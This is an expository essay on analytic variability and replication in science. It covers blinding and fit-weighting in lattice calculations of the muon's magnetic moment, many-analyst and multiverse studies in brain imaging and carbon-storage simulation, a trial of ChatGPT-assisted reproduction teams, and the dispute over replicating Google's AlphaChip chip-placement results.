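For the BMW/DMZ calculation, the researchers multiplied all the vacuum polarisation data by unknown random numbers before analysing them. They removed these factors only when the analysis was final and the manuscript almost complete. Stokes and colleagues write that this kept the result free of conscious and unconscious bias. That claim is a little too strong, because the group had already published a value from many of the same simulations, and a member who compared the blinded data with the old data could probably have worked out the factor. This kind of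 blinding protects honest researchers from being swayed by the result they hope for, but it depends on them not making such comparisons.

*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Fermilab, physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the muon signals to a secret frequency. Each analysis group also added its own unknown offset. Shortly before the end of the analysis, the groups switched to a common offset to compare results and found minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the average. They corrected these problems while the true value was still hidden.

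Blinding does not remove bugs, wrong inputs or forgotten effects. Fermilab's earlier results were also blind, but the collaboration later found a sign error in one of the corrections applied to them. Fixing it and making two other revisions moved the second published result by 98 parts per billion, about half its stated uncertainty. The collaboration made these revisions before it unblinded the final data, so it could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

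BMW later found a possible weakness in its own 2020 calculation, which used the mass of a particle called the omega baryon to convert grid units into physical ones. Other particle states might contaminate this mass, so the group switched to a property of the pion, did the new analysis blind and found that the two conversions agreed.

### Weighting many fits

No computer can use an infinitely fine grid, so the analysts run simulations at several spacings and extrapolate to zero. BMW/DMZ used seven, from about 0.13 down to 0.05 femtometres. The analysts fitted the results with the formula

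A₀ + A₂ a² αₛ^γ(a) + A₄ a⁴ + A₆ a⁶

in which a now stands for the grid spacing, αₛ for the strength of the strong force at that spacing and A₀ for the answer at zero spacing. Theory does not say exactly which terms to keep. The analysts therefore tried fits with and without the last two terms, used six values of γ from 0 to 2.5, and left out some of the coarsest grids. They also varied the inputs within their errors.

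A multiverse analysis would report the results of all these combinations. BMW/DMZ also ran many, but gave each fit a weight based on the Akaike information criterion, a rule for comparing fits of different complexity:

w = exp[−½(χ² + 2n_par − n_data)]

Here χ² measures how far the fit misses the data, n_par is the number of adjustable parameters and n_data is the number of data points. If χ² stays the same, each extra parameter multiplies the weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and each omitted data point multiplies it by 0.61. The penalty for omitting data stops analysts from getting a good fit simply by dropping points that don't match.

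For example, suppose three fits give these results:

| Fit | Result | χ² | Parameters | Data points | w | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 700 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 0.135 | 23% |
| Extra term | 706 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 0.082 | 14% |
| Coarse grids left out | 703 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0.368 | 63% |

Each fit also has a statistical error, say 2 units, so its result is a bell curve. The analysts add the three curves in proportion to their shares and take the median of the sum, which is about 702.7. The total error is half the width of the central 68% of the combined curve. Here it is 2.7, larger than 2 because the fits disagree. BMW/DMZ also calculated a quarter of the width of the central 95% and used the larger figure, in case the combined curve had long tails.

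This method makes it harder to pick a favourite fit, and it sometimes shows that one choice strongly affects the result. The combined curve had two peaks for times below 0.4 femtometres, which came from two ways of defining momentum on a grid, but only one peak in the intermediate window. Analysts still choose which formulas to include, however, and the weights measure only how well each formula fits the available grids. If all the formulas go wrong in the same way at finer spacings, they can agree closely and produce an error estimate that is too small.

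### The 2025 White Paper and the final measurement

In 2025 the Theory Initiative replaced its recommended value. The new White Paper takes the leading vacuum polarisation from lattice calculations alone, averaging the three published full results from BMW (the earlier calculation), RBC/UKQCD and Mainz. The Initiative did not average the collision data because the experiments disagreed too much. Fermilab published its final measurement the same year. The table gives each value after subtracting 11,659,000.

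| Value | Source of the leading vacuum polarisation | Last digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 White Paper | Collision data | 181.0 ± 4.3 |
| The same, with BMW's 2021 result | One lattice calculation | about 195 |
| 2025 White Paper | Three lattice calculations | 203.3 ± 6.2 |
| Measured average, 2025 | Not needed | 207.15 ± 1.45 |

The gap is now 3.9 ± 6.4, well within the error. It shrank mainly because the recommended prediction rose by 22 between 2020 and 2025. The prediction also became less precise, but this explains little of the improved agreement. The measurement is now 4.3 times as precise as the prediction, so the theoretical error could still mask a small contribution from new particles.

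The lattice results need support from something other than the measurement. Using the measurement to prove them right would be circular, because the purpose of comparing the two is to find out whether the Standard Model is complete. If undiscovered particles added 20 units to the muon's magnetism and the lattice results were 20 units too high, prediction and experiment would still agree.

### How independent are the lattice groups?

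Lattice groups read one another's papers, use the same windows and adopt one another's techniques. Stokes and colleagues credit groups around the world for the methods that made their precision possible. Some groups also share simulations. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, describe the Mainz group's use of samples that a wider project called CLS generated. Moningi, Aubin and colleagues (2026) ran part of their calculation on samples from MILC, which also works with Fermilab and HPQCD. Two results from the same samples share random fluctuations and any flaw in how the samples were produced, so they are weaker evidence than two separate calculations.

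The groups differ in how they put quarks on a grid, which is among the harder parts of the method. BMW uses "staggered" quarks and Mainz uses "Wilson" quarks, and the early window results together used six such schemes. The schemes have different errors on a coarse grid and should agree only as the spacing shrinks to zero, so a mistake in one scheme's extrapolation would be unlikely to appear in all six. The groups share the equations of the strong force, but these are part of the theory they are testing. In the comparison of codes for solids, the shared equations were an approximation.

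For the 2020 consensus to be right, an error shared by the lattice calculations would have to raise their results by about 3%, several times the reported uncertainty of the best ones. A shared error of half a percent is much more plausible. It would hardly affect the disagreement with the collision data, but it would matter once theorists try to match the precision of the final measurement.

Decays of the tau, a heavier relative of the electron and muon, provide a check from outside lattice QCD. A tau can decay into two pions, and an approximate symmetry between up and down quarks relates the rate of this decay to the rate at which electron-positron collisions produce pions. Allen, Boito and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the hadronic vacuum polarization*, corrected tau data for the small violations of this symmetry and found generally good agreement with the lattice. The corrections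 rely partly on a model, and the tau and collision data disagree about one of the decays into four pions. But because the tau data don't come from lattice simulations, their agreement is stronger evidence than another lattice result would be.

### The collision data in 2026

Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) reports that the new calculations seem to have ended a 25-year-old problem with the muon but created a conflict with results from collision experiments.

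BaBar and KLOE, two of the most important experiments, already disagreed about the rate of pion-pair production when the Theory Initiative wrote its 2020 paper. In 2023 a third, CMD-3, reported a higher rate than either. Davies writes that this doubled the existing tension and made it hard to see how to take an average. With CMD-3's pion data in place of the older data, the collision method gives 235.6 for the intermediate window, which agrees better with the lattice. But most of the other collision results still disagree with it.

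The same pattern appears in a smaller term, the next-order vacuum polarisation, which lowers the muon's anomaly by about 10 units. Beltran and colleagues calculated it on the lattice, and their value differs by 4.6 standard deviations from a 2019 estimate that used collision data without CMD-3. Both calculations use much the same inputs as their leading-order counterparts, so this disagreement is not really a second piece of evidence.

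Nobody has explained why the experiments differ. CMD-3 could be right and the older experiments wrong, but CMD-3's agreement with the lattice does not show where the older ones erred. Aguillard and colleagues' final report says that physicists must resolve the tension before they can make a firm comparison with theory. Several teams are reanalysing old data or analysing new data, and others are improving the simulations used to correct for extra photons. The Belle II experiment in Japan has measured a three-pion production rate 2.5 standard deviations above BaBar's and is now analysing the more important two-pion process.

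MUonE, a planned experiment at CERN, would fire muons at the electrons in a fixed target and measure how they scatter. The vacuum polarisation slightly changes the scattering pattern, so the experimenters could extract the leading term directly from it, without using electron-positron collisions or lattice calculations.

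## One dataset, many analysts

The BMW/DMZ physicists fitted their lattice data in many ways, but they worked as one project and combined the fits into a single answer. In a many-analyst study, organisers give separate teams the same data and question, and each team chooses its own method. Any differences between their answers must then come from the analysis.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

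Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, ran such a study with data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of nerve activity. They gave 70 teams the scans of 108 volunteers who made risky decisions about gains and losses in the scanner. All but one of the teams had already published fMRI research.

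The organisers fixed nine hypotheses in advance. Each predicted how activity in a particular brain region would depend on some feature of the task, such as the size of a possible gain. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each hypothesis, and the organisers asked them to work as they usually would in their own laboratories.

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Analysts typically correct for head movement, align each brain with a standard template and smooth the images by averaging neighbouring voxels. They then fit a statistical model of how each voxel responds to the task and choose a cutoff for calling a voxel active, strict enough to limit false alarms among so many voxels. Each step allows several reasonable choices, and no two of the 70 teams made all the same choices.

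| Hypothesis | Teams that found a significant effect | Chance that two random teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 of 70 (84.3%) | 27% |
| 1 | 26 of 70 (37.1%) | 47% |
| 2 | 15 of 70 (21.4%) | 34% |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 4 of 70 each (5.7%) | 11% |

Hypotheses 3, 4 and 6 fell between hypotheses 1 and 2. The last column is calculated from the counts. For hypothesis 1, 26 × 44 = 1,144 of the 2,415 possible pairs of teams (47%) disagree.

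On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where 50% would be an even split. For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams found a significant effect. A researcher who hoped to confirm any one of the hypotheses could therefore have done so with a method that a working laboratory uses.

### Similar maps, different answers

The teams also submitted the maps they had before applying the final cutoff, and these show the strength of the evidence at every voxel. The maps agreed better than one would expect from the yes-or-no answers. For each hypothesis, the maps from a large group of teams had an average correlation with one another of between 0.44 and 0.85. According to the supplement by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 32 teams had a correlation above 0.7 with the average pattern, and only three had a correlation below 0.2.

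The cutoff removed much of this similarity. Suppose analysts call a voxel active if its score exceeds 3.1. A team that calculates 3.2 will report activity and a team that calculates 3.0 will not, although their maps are nearly the same. Among voxels that at least one team counted as active, the median similarity between the final maps was at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The answers still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one cutoff method and one definition of each region to all the earlier maps, so the cutoff was not the whole explanation. The maps must already have differed in the regions that mattered, even if they looked alike across the whole brain.

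Some teams made mistakes, but these explain little of the disagreement. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of the main group's. Four of them had not properly separated the response to a larger gain from the brain's general response to the task. Even in the main group for hypothesis 1, whose maps resembled one another, 38% of the teams answered yes and 62% no.

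The organisers also pooled the maps, allowing for the fact that they all came from the same volunteers, and found support for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. Hypothesis 5 was the only one that a majority of teams had supported, so a vote would have rejected the other three. Many teams may have detected real effects that fell just short of their own cutoffs. But the dozens of analyses all used the same 108 people, so pooling them cannot show that the effects would appear in a new sample.

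It was hard to tell which analysis choices mattered. Teams with smoother maps reported significant results more often. The odds of a significant result were 6.7 times as high for teams that used the program FSL as for teams that used its rival SPM, but a second statistical method did not consistently confirm the difference. About half the teams started from images the organisers had already cleaned up in a standard way, and this had no detectable effect on their answers.

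Before releasing the results, the organisers ran two prediction markets, one for members of the teams and one for other researchers. Traders used tokens worth 50 dollars to bet on the share of teams that had found a significant effect for each hypothesis, and the organisers paid them according to how well they did. The average forecast was 60% among team members and 69% among other researchers. The true average was between 25% and 30%.

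Team members put the hypotheses in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, probably because they knew their own results and traded accordingly. The correlation is uncertain because there were only nine hypotheses, but traders in both markets greatly overestimated how often teams would find an effect. A reader who sees a single published analysis is unlikely to judge this better than team members who had analysed the same scans.

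### Running every combination

A many-analyst study takes a lot of work. The teams' analyses also differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which choice changed the answer. In a multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, a single team runs every combination of reasonable choices.

Suppose a school gives maths tutoring to a random half of its 400 pupils. An analyst could judge whether the tutoring worked by a national exam, school grades or a quiz the tutors wrote. She also has three ways to treat missing scores, three ways to treat extreme ones, three rules for excluding pupils and three sets of background facts to adjust for. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 possible analyses.

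Suppose 90 of the 243 analyses, or 37%, find a significant benefit. That share alone is not very informative, so the analyst sorts the results by option. Each of the three measures of success is used in 81 analyses. The benefit is significant in 78 of those that use the tutors' quiz, 9 that use the national exam and 3 that use grades. The other four choices hardly affect the result, so the main question is whether the quiz is a fair test.

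Uri Simonsohn and colleagues developed a similar method called the specification curve. It plots the estimated effects from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. They added a test of whether the results as a whole could be due to chance.

If the tutoring did nothing, about 12 of the 243 analyses (5%) would be significant on average. But all the analyses use the same pupils, so a chance difference that makes one significant will often make many others significant too. To allow for this, the analyst shuffles the labels that record who had tutoring, which removes any real effect, and reruns all 243 analyses. The analyst does this 500 times. If only 10 of the 500 shuffles give 90 or more significant results, the joint p-value is 10/500 = 0.02.

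At one minute each, the 243 analyses take about four hours on one processor, but repeating them all for 500 shuffles takes 84 days. Ten choices with three options each would make 59,049 analyses before any shuffling. A brain-imaging group, or a group whose simulator takes days for a single run, cannot run every combination and has to select a few.

In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analysis methods on the brain scans of 1,080 people and published the resulting maps. They also published results for 1,000 groups of 50 people. Without repeating these analyses, other researchers can compare the effect of changing the method with the effect of changing the volunteers.

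### Are all the options defensible?

In the tutoring example, the quiz is a poor measure of mathematical ability because the tutors may have taught its questions. Without the quiz, 162 analyses remain and only 12 (7%) are significant, which is close to what chance would produce. The full multiverse made the evidence look mixed, even though there was little sign of a benefit on either of the two fair measures. The joint test would not have corrected this mistake, because the tutoring really did raise quiz scores.

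Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued in 2021 that analysts should combine analysis options in a multiverse only if they have reason to think them equally good. An option that is known to be worse, or that answers a different question, widens the spread of results without showing how uncertain the result is. Many multiverse analyses do not make this distinction. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the maps of 55 of the 70 brain-imaging teams, explicitly assumes that all the methods are correct.

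Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl raised a related objection when they reanalysed an earlier many-analyst study. Its organisers had asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and the teams' estimates varied widely. Auspurg and Brüderl argued that the question was unclear because one analyst could take it to mean the overall difference in red cards, and another the difference between players who are alike in other respects. Once they defined the quantity precisely, the results fell within a narrow range. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, also attribute part of the variation in such studies to avoidable pitfalls.

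These objections are right about how to read a multiverse. Its spread is not an error bar, because anyone can widen it by adding a bad option or narrow it by leaving out a good one. But the objections do not account for the disagreement in the brain-imaging results. Each hypothesis there specified a brain region and a feature of the task, and the answers still varied after the organisers applied a single definition of each region. Some of the teams' methods were surely worse than others, but published researchers use them, so the literature contains the same mixture.

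One way to sort good analysis options from bad is to test them on simulated data, for which the organisers know the right answer. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge that did this for PET, which images the brain with a radioactive tracer. The participants had fewer choices to make than in a real study, but their results still differed.

Lattice physicists weight each fit by how well it matches the data, but no such score exists for choosing the tutoring analyst's measure of success, so someone has to judge. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) included this kind of judgment in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers independently reanalysed one claim, and peers then evaluated whether the statistics were appropriate.

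The studies date from 2009 to 2018 and cover fields such as economics, psychology, political science and criminology. Aczel and colleagues chose them by stratified random sampling, so their project is more informative about ordinary research than one set of brain scans. They describe the influence of analysts' choices as a "neglected source of uncertainty" and recommend that researchers explore and report it.

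### Eighteen teams and one carbon store

Simulations involve similar choices, even when everyone starts from the same written problem. *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that predict how carbon dioxide spreads after injection into deep rock. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 submitted valid results. In the case that all 18 attempted, two wells inject carbon dioxide into a slice of rock 8.4 kilometres wide, and the simulation covers the next thousand years.

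Nobody knows the right answer to this problem, so the organisers could only compare the submissions with one another. They tried to remove ambiguity by specifying the rock properties and the equations, asking four likely participants to try out the drafts, and holding two workshops where groups could compare early results. Each group also filled in a questionnaire about its program, grid and numerical methods.

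The organisers then calculated a distance between each pair of submissions from 15 measures of pressure, temperature and where the carbon dioxide went. For each measure, they divided the difference between the two submissions by the median difference across all pairs. To keep one extreme value from dominating, they replaced any ratio x above 1 with 1 + ln x, then averaged the results and converted the average back to the original scale. A pair that differs by the median amount on every measure has a distance of 1.

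| Submissions compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| All 34 submissions, on average | 1.31 |
| The 16 that used standard methods on the same grid, on average | 0.89 |
| One team, before and after a moderate refinement of its grid, on average | 0.50 |
| One team, two programs (two such teams) | 0.62 and 0.91 |
| Different teams, same program (three teams using SLB IX) | 0.62, 0.67 and 0.78 |

The 16 standard submissions should have been nearly identical, but they differed from one another more than a single team's results did when it refined its grid. Nordbotten and colleagues conclude that unreported human choices mattered at least as much as the computational choices the teams reported.

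This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. "Human choices" means whatever the questionnaires did not explain, which includes numerical settings such as how precisely a program solves its equations at each step. The comparison between teams and programs also relies on very few pairs. In a three-dimensional version of the problem, two teams that both used the program OPM Flow were 0.40 apart, while one team's results from two programs were 1.05 apart. This suggests that the software plays a larger role.

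The mistakes are better evidence that set-up matters. One group placed a well 100 metres too high in all its three-dimensional runs, and another set the wrong condition at the top of the rock. After the deadline, participants or organisers had to update or correct about 80% of the data in the comparison. These groups were experienced and knew others would inspect their results. A group that publishes a single simulation has no results from other groups that could reveal a misplaced well.

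The submissions did agree on some practical questions. Most predicted that only negligible amounts of carbon dioxide would enter the sealing rock or reach the edges of the model. But even in the main group of submissions, predictions of how much gas would reach a second storage zone varied by a factor of two to three.

Agreement between teams also did not guarantee accuracy. Three groups repeated their runs on grids of 1.6 million cells, and the average distance between their results rose from 0.48 to 0.66. The simulation with the finest grid was an outlier in how much the carbon dioxide mixed with the water. Finer grids generally produced more mixing, so the standard grid was probably too coarse. The many groups that used it may have agreed partly because they shared its error. Most groups did not run a much finer grid, which would have needed far more computing.

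Knut-Andreas Lie and Olav Møyner, who took part in the benchmark, have since tested a possible way to find choices that a written description leaves out. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026), they and their colleagues built an AI agent that sets up simulations of underground flow from a plain-language description and logs its assumptions. The log missed the choices left to the simulator's default settings, and a human author could easily overlook them too.

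They also had the agent rebuild a known simulation from increasingly abstract descriptions. If the rebuilt versions differ, the description is missing a detail, which its author can add before publication. But this check finds only gaps that the agent fills in different ways. If the agent always fills a gap with the same default, the versions will match, and only a comparison with the original simulation can reveal the gap.

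### AI teams as checkers

All these checks require skilled labour. Even reproduction, the simplest, costs about 365 dollars per study on average at ten leading economics journals, according to an estimate that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They tested whether ChatGPT could help.

At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to follow its instructions. Members of these AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves, so they passed the files to ChatGPT.

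Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science study, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The organisers counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the study's claims, and a robustness check as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the study's method.

| Measure | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
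|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The reproduction rates show how well the teams did at a task known to be possible. The organisers had already reproduced all the selected results, changing little more than file paths. The rates therefore do not show what share of published studies can be reproduced.

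The AI-assisted teams, which used ChatGPT, were not measurably faster or more successful at reproduction than the human-only teams, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. The gap in errors is less certain than it looks from the averages, because a few strong teams may account for much of it. The number of errors found varied greatly from team to team, and human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found many more than the rest.

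All three groups missed most of the errors the organisers knew about, and the average team missed 85% of them. The regression estimates imply that human-only teams missed about 78%, AI-assisted teams about 82% and AI-led teams about 93%. So a day's work by three researchers will usually show whether the code produces the published numbers, but it is a weak test of whether the code is correct.

The results for AI are also out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, and members of AI-led teams later described made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and files too long for the model to process. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do. Newer models can work through a folder of code and data with much less help, so someone would have to repeat the trial to find out how they compare with researchers.

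Even a 37% success rate could save money on reproduction, because a program can check whether the output matches the published table. If AI handled that share at almost no cost and people did the rest, the average cost would fall from $365 to about $230. In the trial, however, each AI-led team still occupied about three researchers, so the saving depends on the AI working unattended. The robustness checks would be harder to automate. Six AI-led teams proposed no good ones, mostly because their suggestions were unclear or repeated analyses the original authors had run.

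## Google's chip-placement method and the dispute over its replication

The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' trial had the original code and data for every study they checked. Researchers who tried to check a chip-design program from Google had only part of its code in readable form, almost none of the chips Google had tested it on, and far fewer processors than Google had used. They found that the program often did worse than a technique from 1983. Its inventors replied that the researchers had never run it properly.

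### Placing macros on a chip

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing units. Each block contains macros, which are large components such as memories, and many small logic gates called standard cells. Engineers decide where to put the macros, and software then fits the cells around them and routes the wires. A poor arrangement lengthens wires, delays signals and crowds too many wires into some areas. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one arrangement, and engineers may work on a layout for months.

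Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, used reinforcement learning instead, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their program, later named AlphaChip, places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler program then spreads out clusters of standard cells. A full evaluation of every attempt would take far too long, so the reward is the negative of a quick estimate called the proxy cost:

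proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion estimates how many wires need the same space, density measures how full the most crowded parts of the grid are, and λ and γ are weights the designers choose. The program gets no reward until it has placed the last macro. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) links this delay to AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, meaning it needs many attempts to learn.

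The program can train on other blocks first, which is called pre-training. For the main results in *Nature*, it pre-trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours and then trained on each new block for up to six hours, using 16 graphics processors (GPUs). Mirhoseini and colleagues described the layouts as "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers in all key metrics. The table gives some of their results for five blocks of Google's TPU, a chip for artificial intelligence. Each pair shows the engineers' figure and then the program's, and lower is better.

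| TPU block | Lateness of the slowest signal (picoseconds) | Total lateness of all signals (nanoseconds) | Wire length (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

Google's program did better than the human designers on the slowest signal in all five blocks. Its total lateness was worse in three of them, so calling the results "comparable" on that measure is generous. It also beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, on the slowest signal in every block, though RePlAce produced shorter wires in three. Google keeps the TPU blocks secret, so outsiders cannot repeat these comparisons. The paper's only public test design was a processor called Ariane.

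### The rebuild in San Diego

Google published code for the method in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested it at the University of California, San Diego, and reported the results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had supplied two functions only in compiled form: the one that calculates the proxy cost and the one that spreads out the standard cells. The group worked out what these functions did and wrote open versions.

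The code also differed from the description in *Nature*. The paper set both λ and γ to 0.01, but the code set them to 0.5 and 1.0, and Google engineers advised the group to use 0.5 for both. The code also required an initial placement from other design software, a requirement the paper had not mentioned.

Cheng and colleagues used three open designs with 133, 220 and 324 macros. They prepared each for 45 and 12 nanometre (nm) manufacturing processes, which made six test cases. They compared Google's program with human experts, simulated annealing, RePlAce, AutoDMP (from the chip company Nvidia) and a commercial placer from the software company Cadence. They then finished every layout with the same Cadence software.

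Like the Monte Carlo programs for supercooled water, simulated annealing makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, but it accepts changes for the worse less and less often as the run goes on. This lets it escape poor arrangements early and settle down later. The group ran 320 copies for 12.5 hours and kept the layout with the lowest proxy cost.

Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's program in four of the six cases and used less wire in five. Google's program had less total lateness than annealing in four. Cadence's placer used less wire than Google's program in all six cases, and the gap was widest for the design with 220 macros. At 45 nm, that design needed 36.8 metres of wire with Google's program, 30.9 with annealing, 25.9 with the human layout and 23.1 with Cadence's placer. But on Ariane at 45 nm, Google's program had the least lateness of all.

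The group also checked whether a low proxy cost leads to a good chip. For 15 of the program's better layouts, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between proxy cost and the final result was 0.26 for wire length and 0.05 for total lateness. If there are no ties, a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of layouts rank in the same order on both measures. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore had shorter wires in about 63% of pairs and less total lateness in about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

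In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined the San Diego results with those of an unpublished study by a second team at Google. He concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the work had undermined the *Nature* paper's integrity.

### Five objections and a second test

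Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not run the method described in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues responded with new tests, reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. The table shows the conditions in dispute. Experience collectors are processes that generate trial layouts from which the program learns.

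| Condition | *Nature* paper | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's pre-trained weights, and the group's own pre-training |
| Experience collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on the new design | Up to 6 hours | 200 rounds | 400 rounds |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm added |

Goldie and colleagues consider pre-training the method's key advantage. They compare the 2023 test to judging the Go program AlphaGo without training it on any games. They report that on Ariane, Google's program needed 48 hours from scratch to approach the results it reached in six hours after pre-training. But this suggests that an outsider could largely make up for the lack of pre-training with a longer run.

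Google released its trained weights in 2024, and Google DeepMind announced the release in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. The group could then test pre-training directly. On three versions of Ariane, the pre-trained program took about as long to reach a good layout as the program trained from scratch. Google's researchers had reported a fivefold difference in 2022. Pre-training did help on an enlarged version with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed.

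The updated test still used half as many GPUs and collectors as the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues found that adding more than 256 collectors brought little extra speed. They also cite a 2022 paper in which Google's researchers recommended the batch size (the number of examples the program learns from at each step) that the group used. Their runs were also much longer. For the 220-macro design at 7 nm, the pre-trained program ran on 8 GPUs for 58 hours, or 466 GPU-hours, while the *Nature* paper allowed at most 16 GPUs for 6 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. Running fewer processors for longer may not be equivalent, but a shortage of total GPU time probably does not explain the poor results.

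The complaint about stopping early was stronger. Goldie and colleagues examined Cheng and colleagues' own plots of four runs from 2023. Two runs were still improving when they ended, and the other two had become unstable. For the update, Cheng and colleagues doubled the training and repeated failed runs before giving up on them. They found that when two runs used the same machine, design and random seed, one could succeed and the other fail.

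Goldie and colleagues also argued that modern chips have different wiring problems from older ones, so the proxy cost may need different weights for older processes. The replication group therefore converted Google's public 7 nm version of Ariane into a standard format and made copies two and four times as large. In the table, "AlphaChip" means the program starting from Google's trained weights, and the wire lengths are estimates from before the final wiring.

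| Macros | Measure | AlphaChip | Annealing | Human experts | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | Proxy cost | 0.761 | 0.750 | 1.126 | 0.946 |
| 133 | Wire length (m) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 266 | Proxy cost | 0.735 | 0.729 | 1.111 | 0.951 |
| 266 | Wire length (m) | 1.88 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 532 | Proxy cost | 0.707 | 0.693 | 1.233 | 0.992 |
| 532 | Wire length (m) | 3.89 | 3.42 | 3.83 | 3.05 |

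AlphaChip took 55 to 189 hours on these designs, while annealing took 7 to 11 hours without any GPUs. Annealing's proxy cost is only 1–2% lower, about the same as the random variation between runs that the group measured on another version of Ariane. However, its wires are 12–14% shorter, and wire length varied by only about 1.5% between those runs.

AlphaChip achieved a much lower proxy cost than the human experts but needed about as much wire. On the 220-macro design at 7 nm, its proxy cost was again lower (0.908 against 1.186), but its finished wires were 36% longer. A lower proxy cost therefore does not reliably produce a better chip.

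Some results favoured Google. On the 220-macro design at 12 nm, AlphaChip had slightly less total lateness than annealing and less than a third as much as Cadence's placer, though the human layout was better still. In 2023 the group had found that the initial placement shortened Google's wires by 7–10%, which suggested that the program benefited from the other software's work. But the group found no such benefit with the newer code, and Goldie and colleagues had found none on a TPU block.

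Other researchers, including Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, have since replicated the group's annealing results. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no outside group that had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* paper's claims.

### *Nature*'s investigation and the parties' interests

Kahng at first praised Google's work. Scimex's *Computers designing themselves* quotes his commentary, published in *Nature* with the paper in 2021, in which he welcomed automated methods that are "better, faster and cheaper". He later retracted the commentary. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note warning that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that the editors were investigating.

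The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the original authors. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes Markov as saying that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed. The editors' decision is evidence against misreporting, but a second peer review cannot replace running the program on new designs.

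Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also say he co-authored the unpublished Google study and did not disclose this when he presented it as a separate evaluation. A Google committee declined to publish that study because it judged that the experiments did not support the conclusions, but the study criticised Google's own method.

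Cheng and Kahng helped to write RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Google designs its own chips with AlphaChip and has a reputation to protect. Goldie and Mirhoseini also have a larger personal stake now. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026), they founded the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. It competes with Synopsys and Cadence, and investors have valued it at $4 billion.

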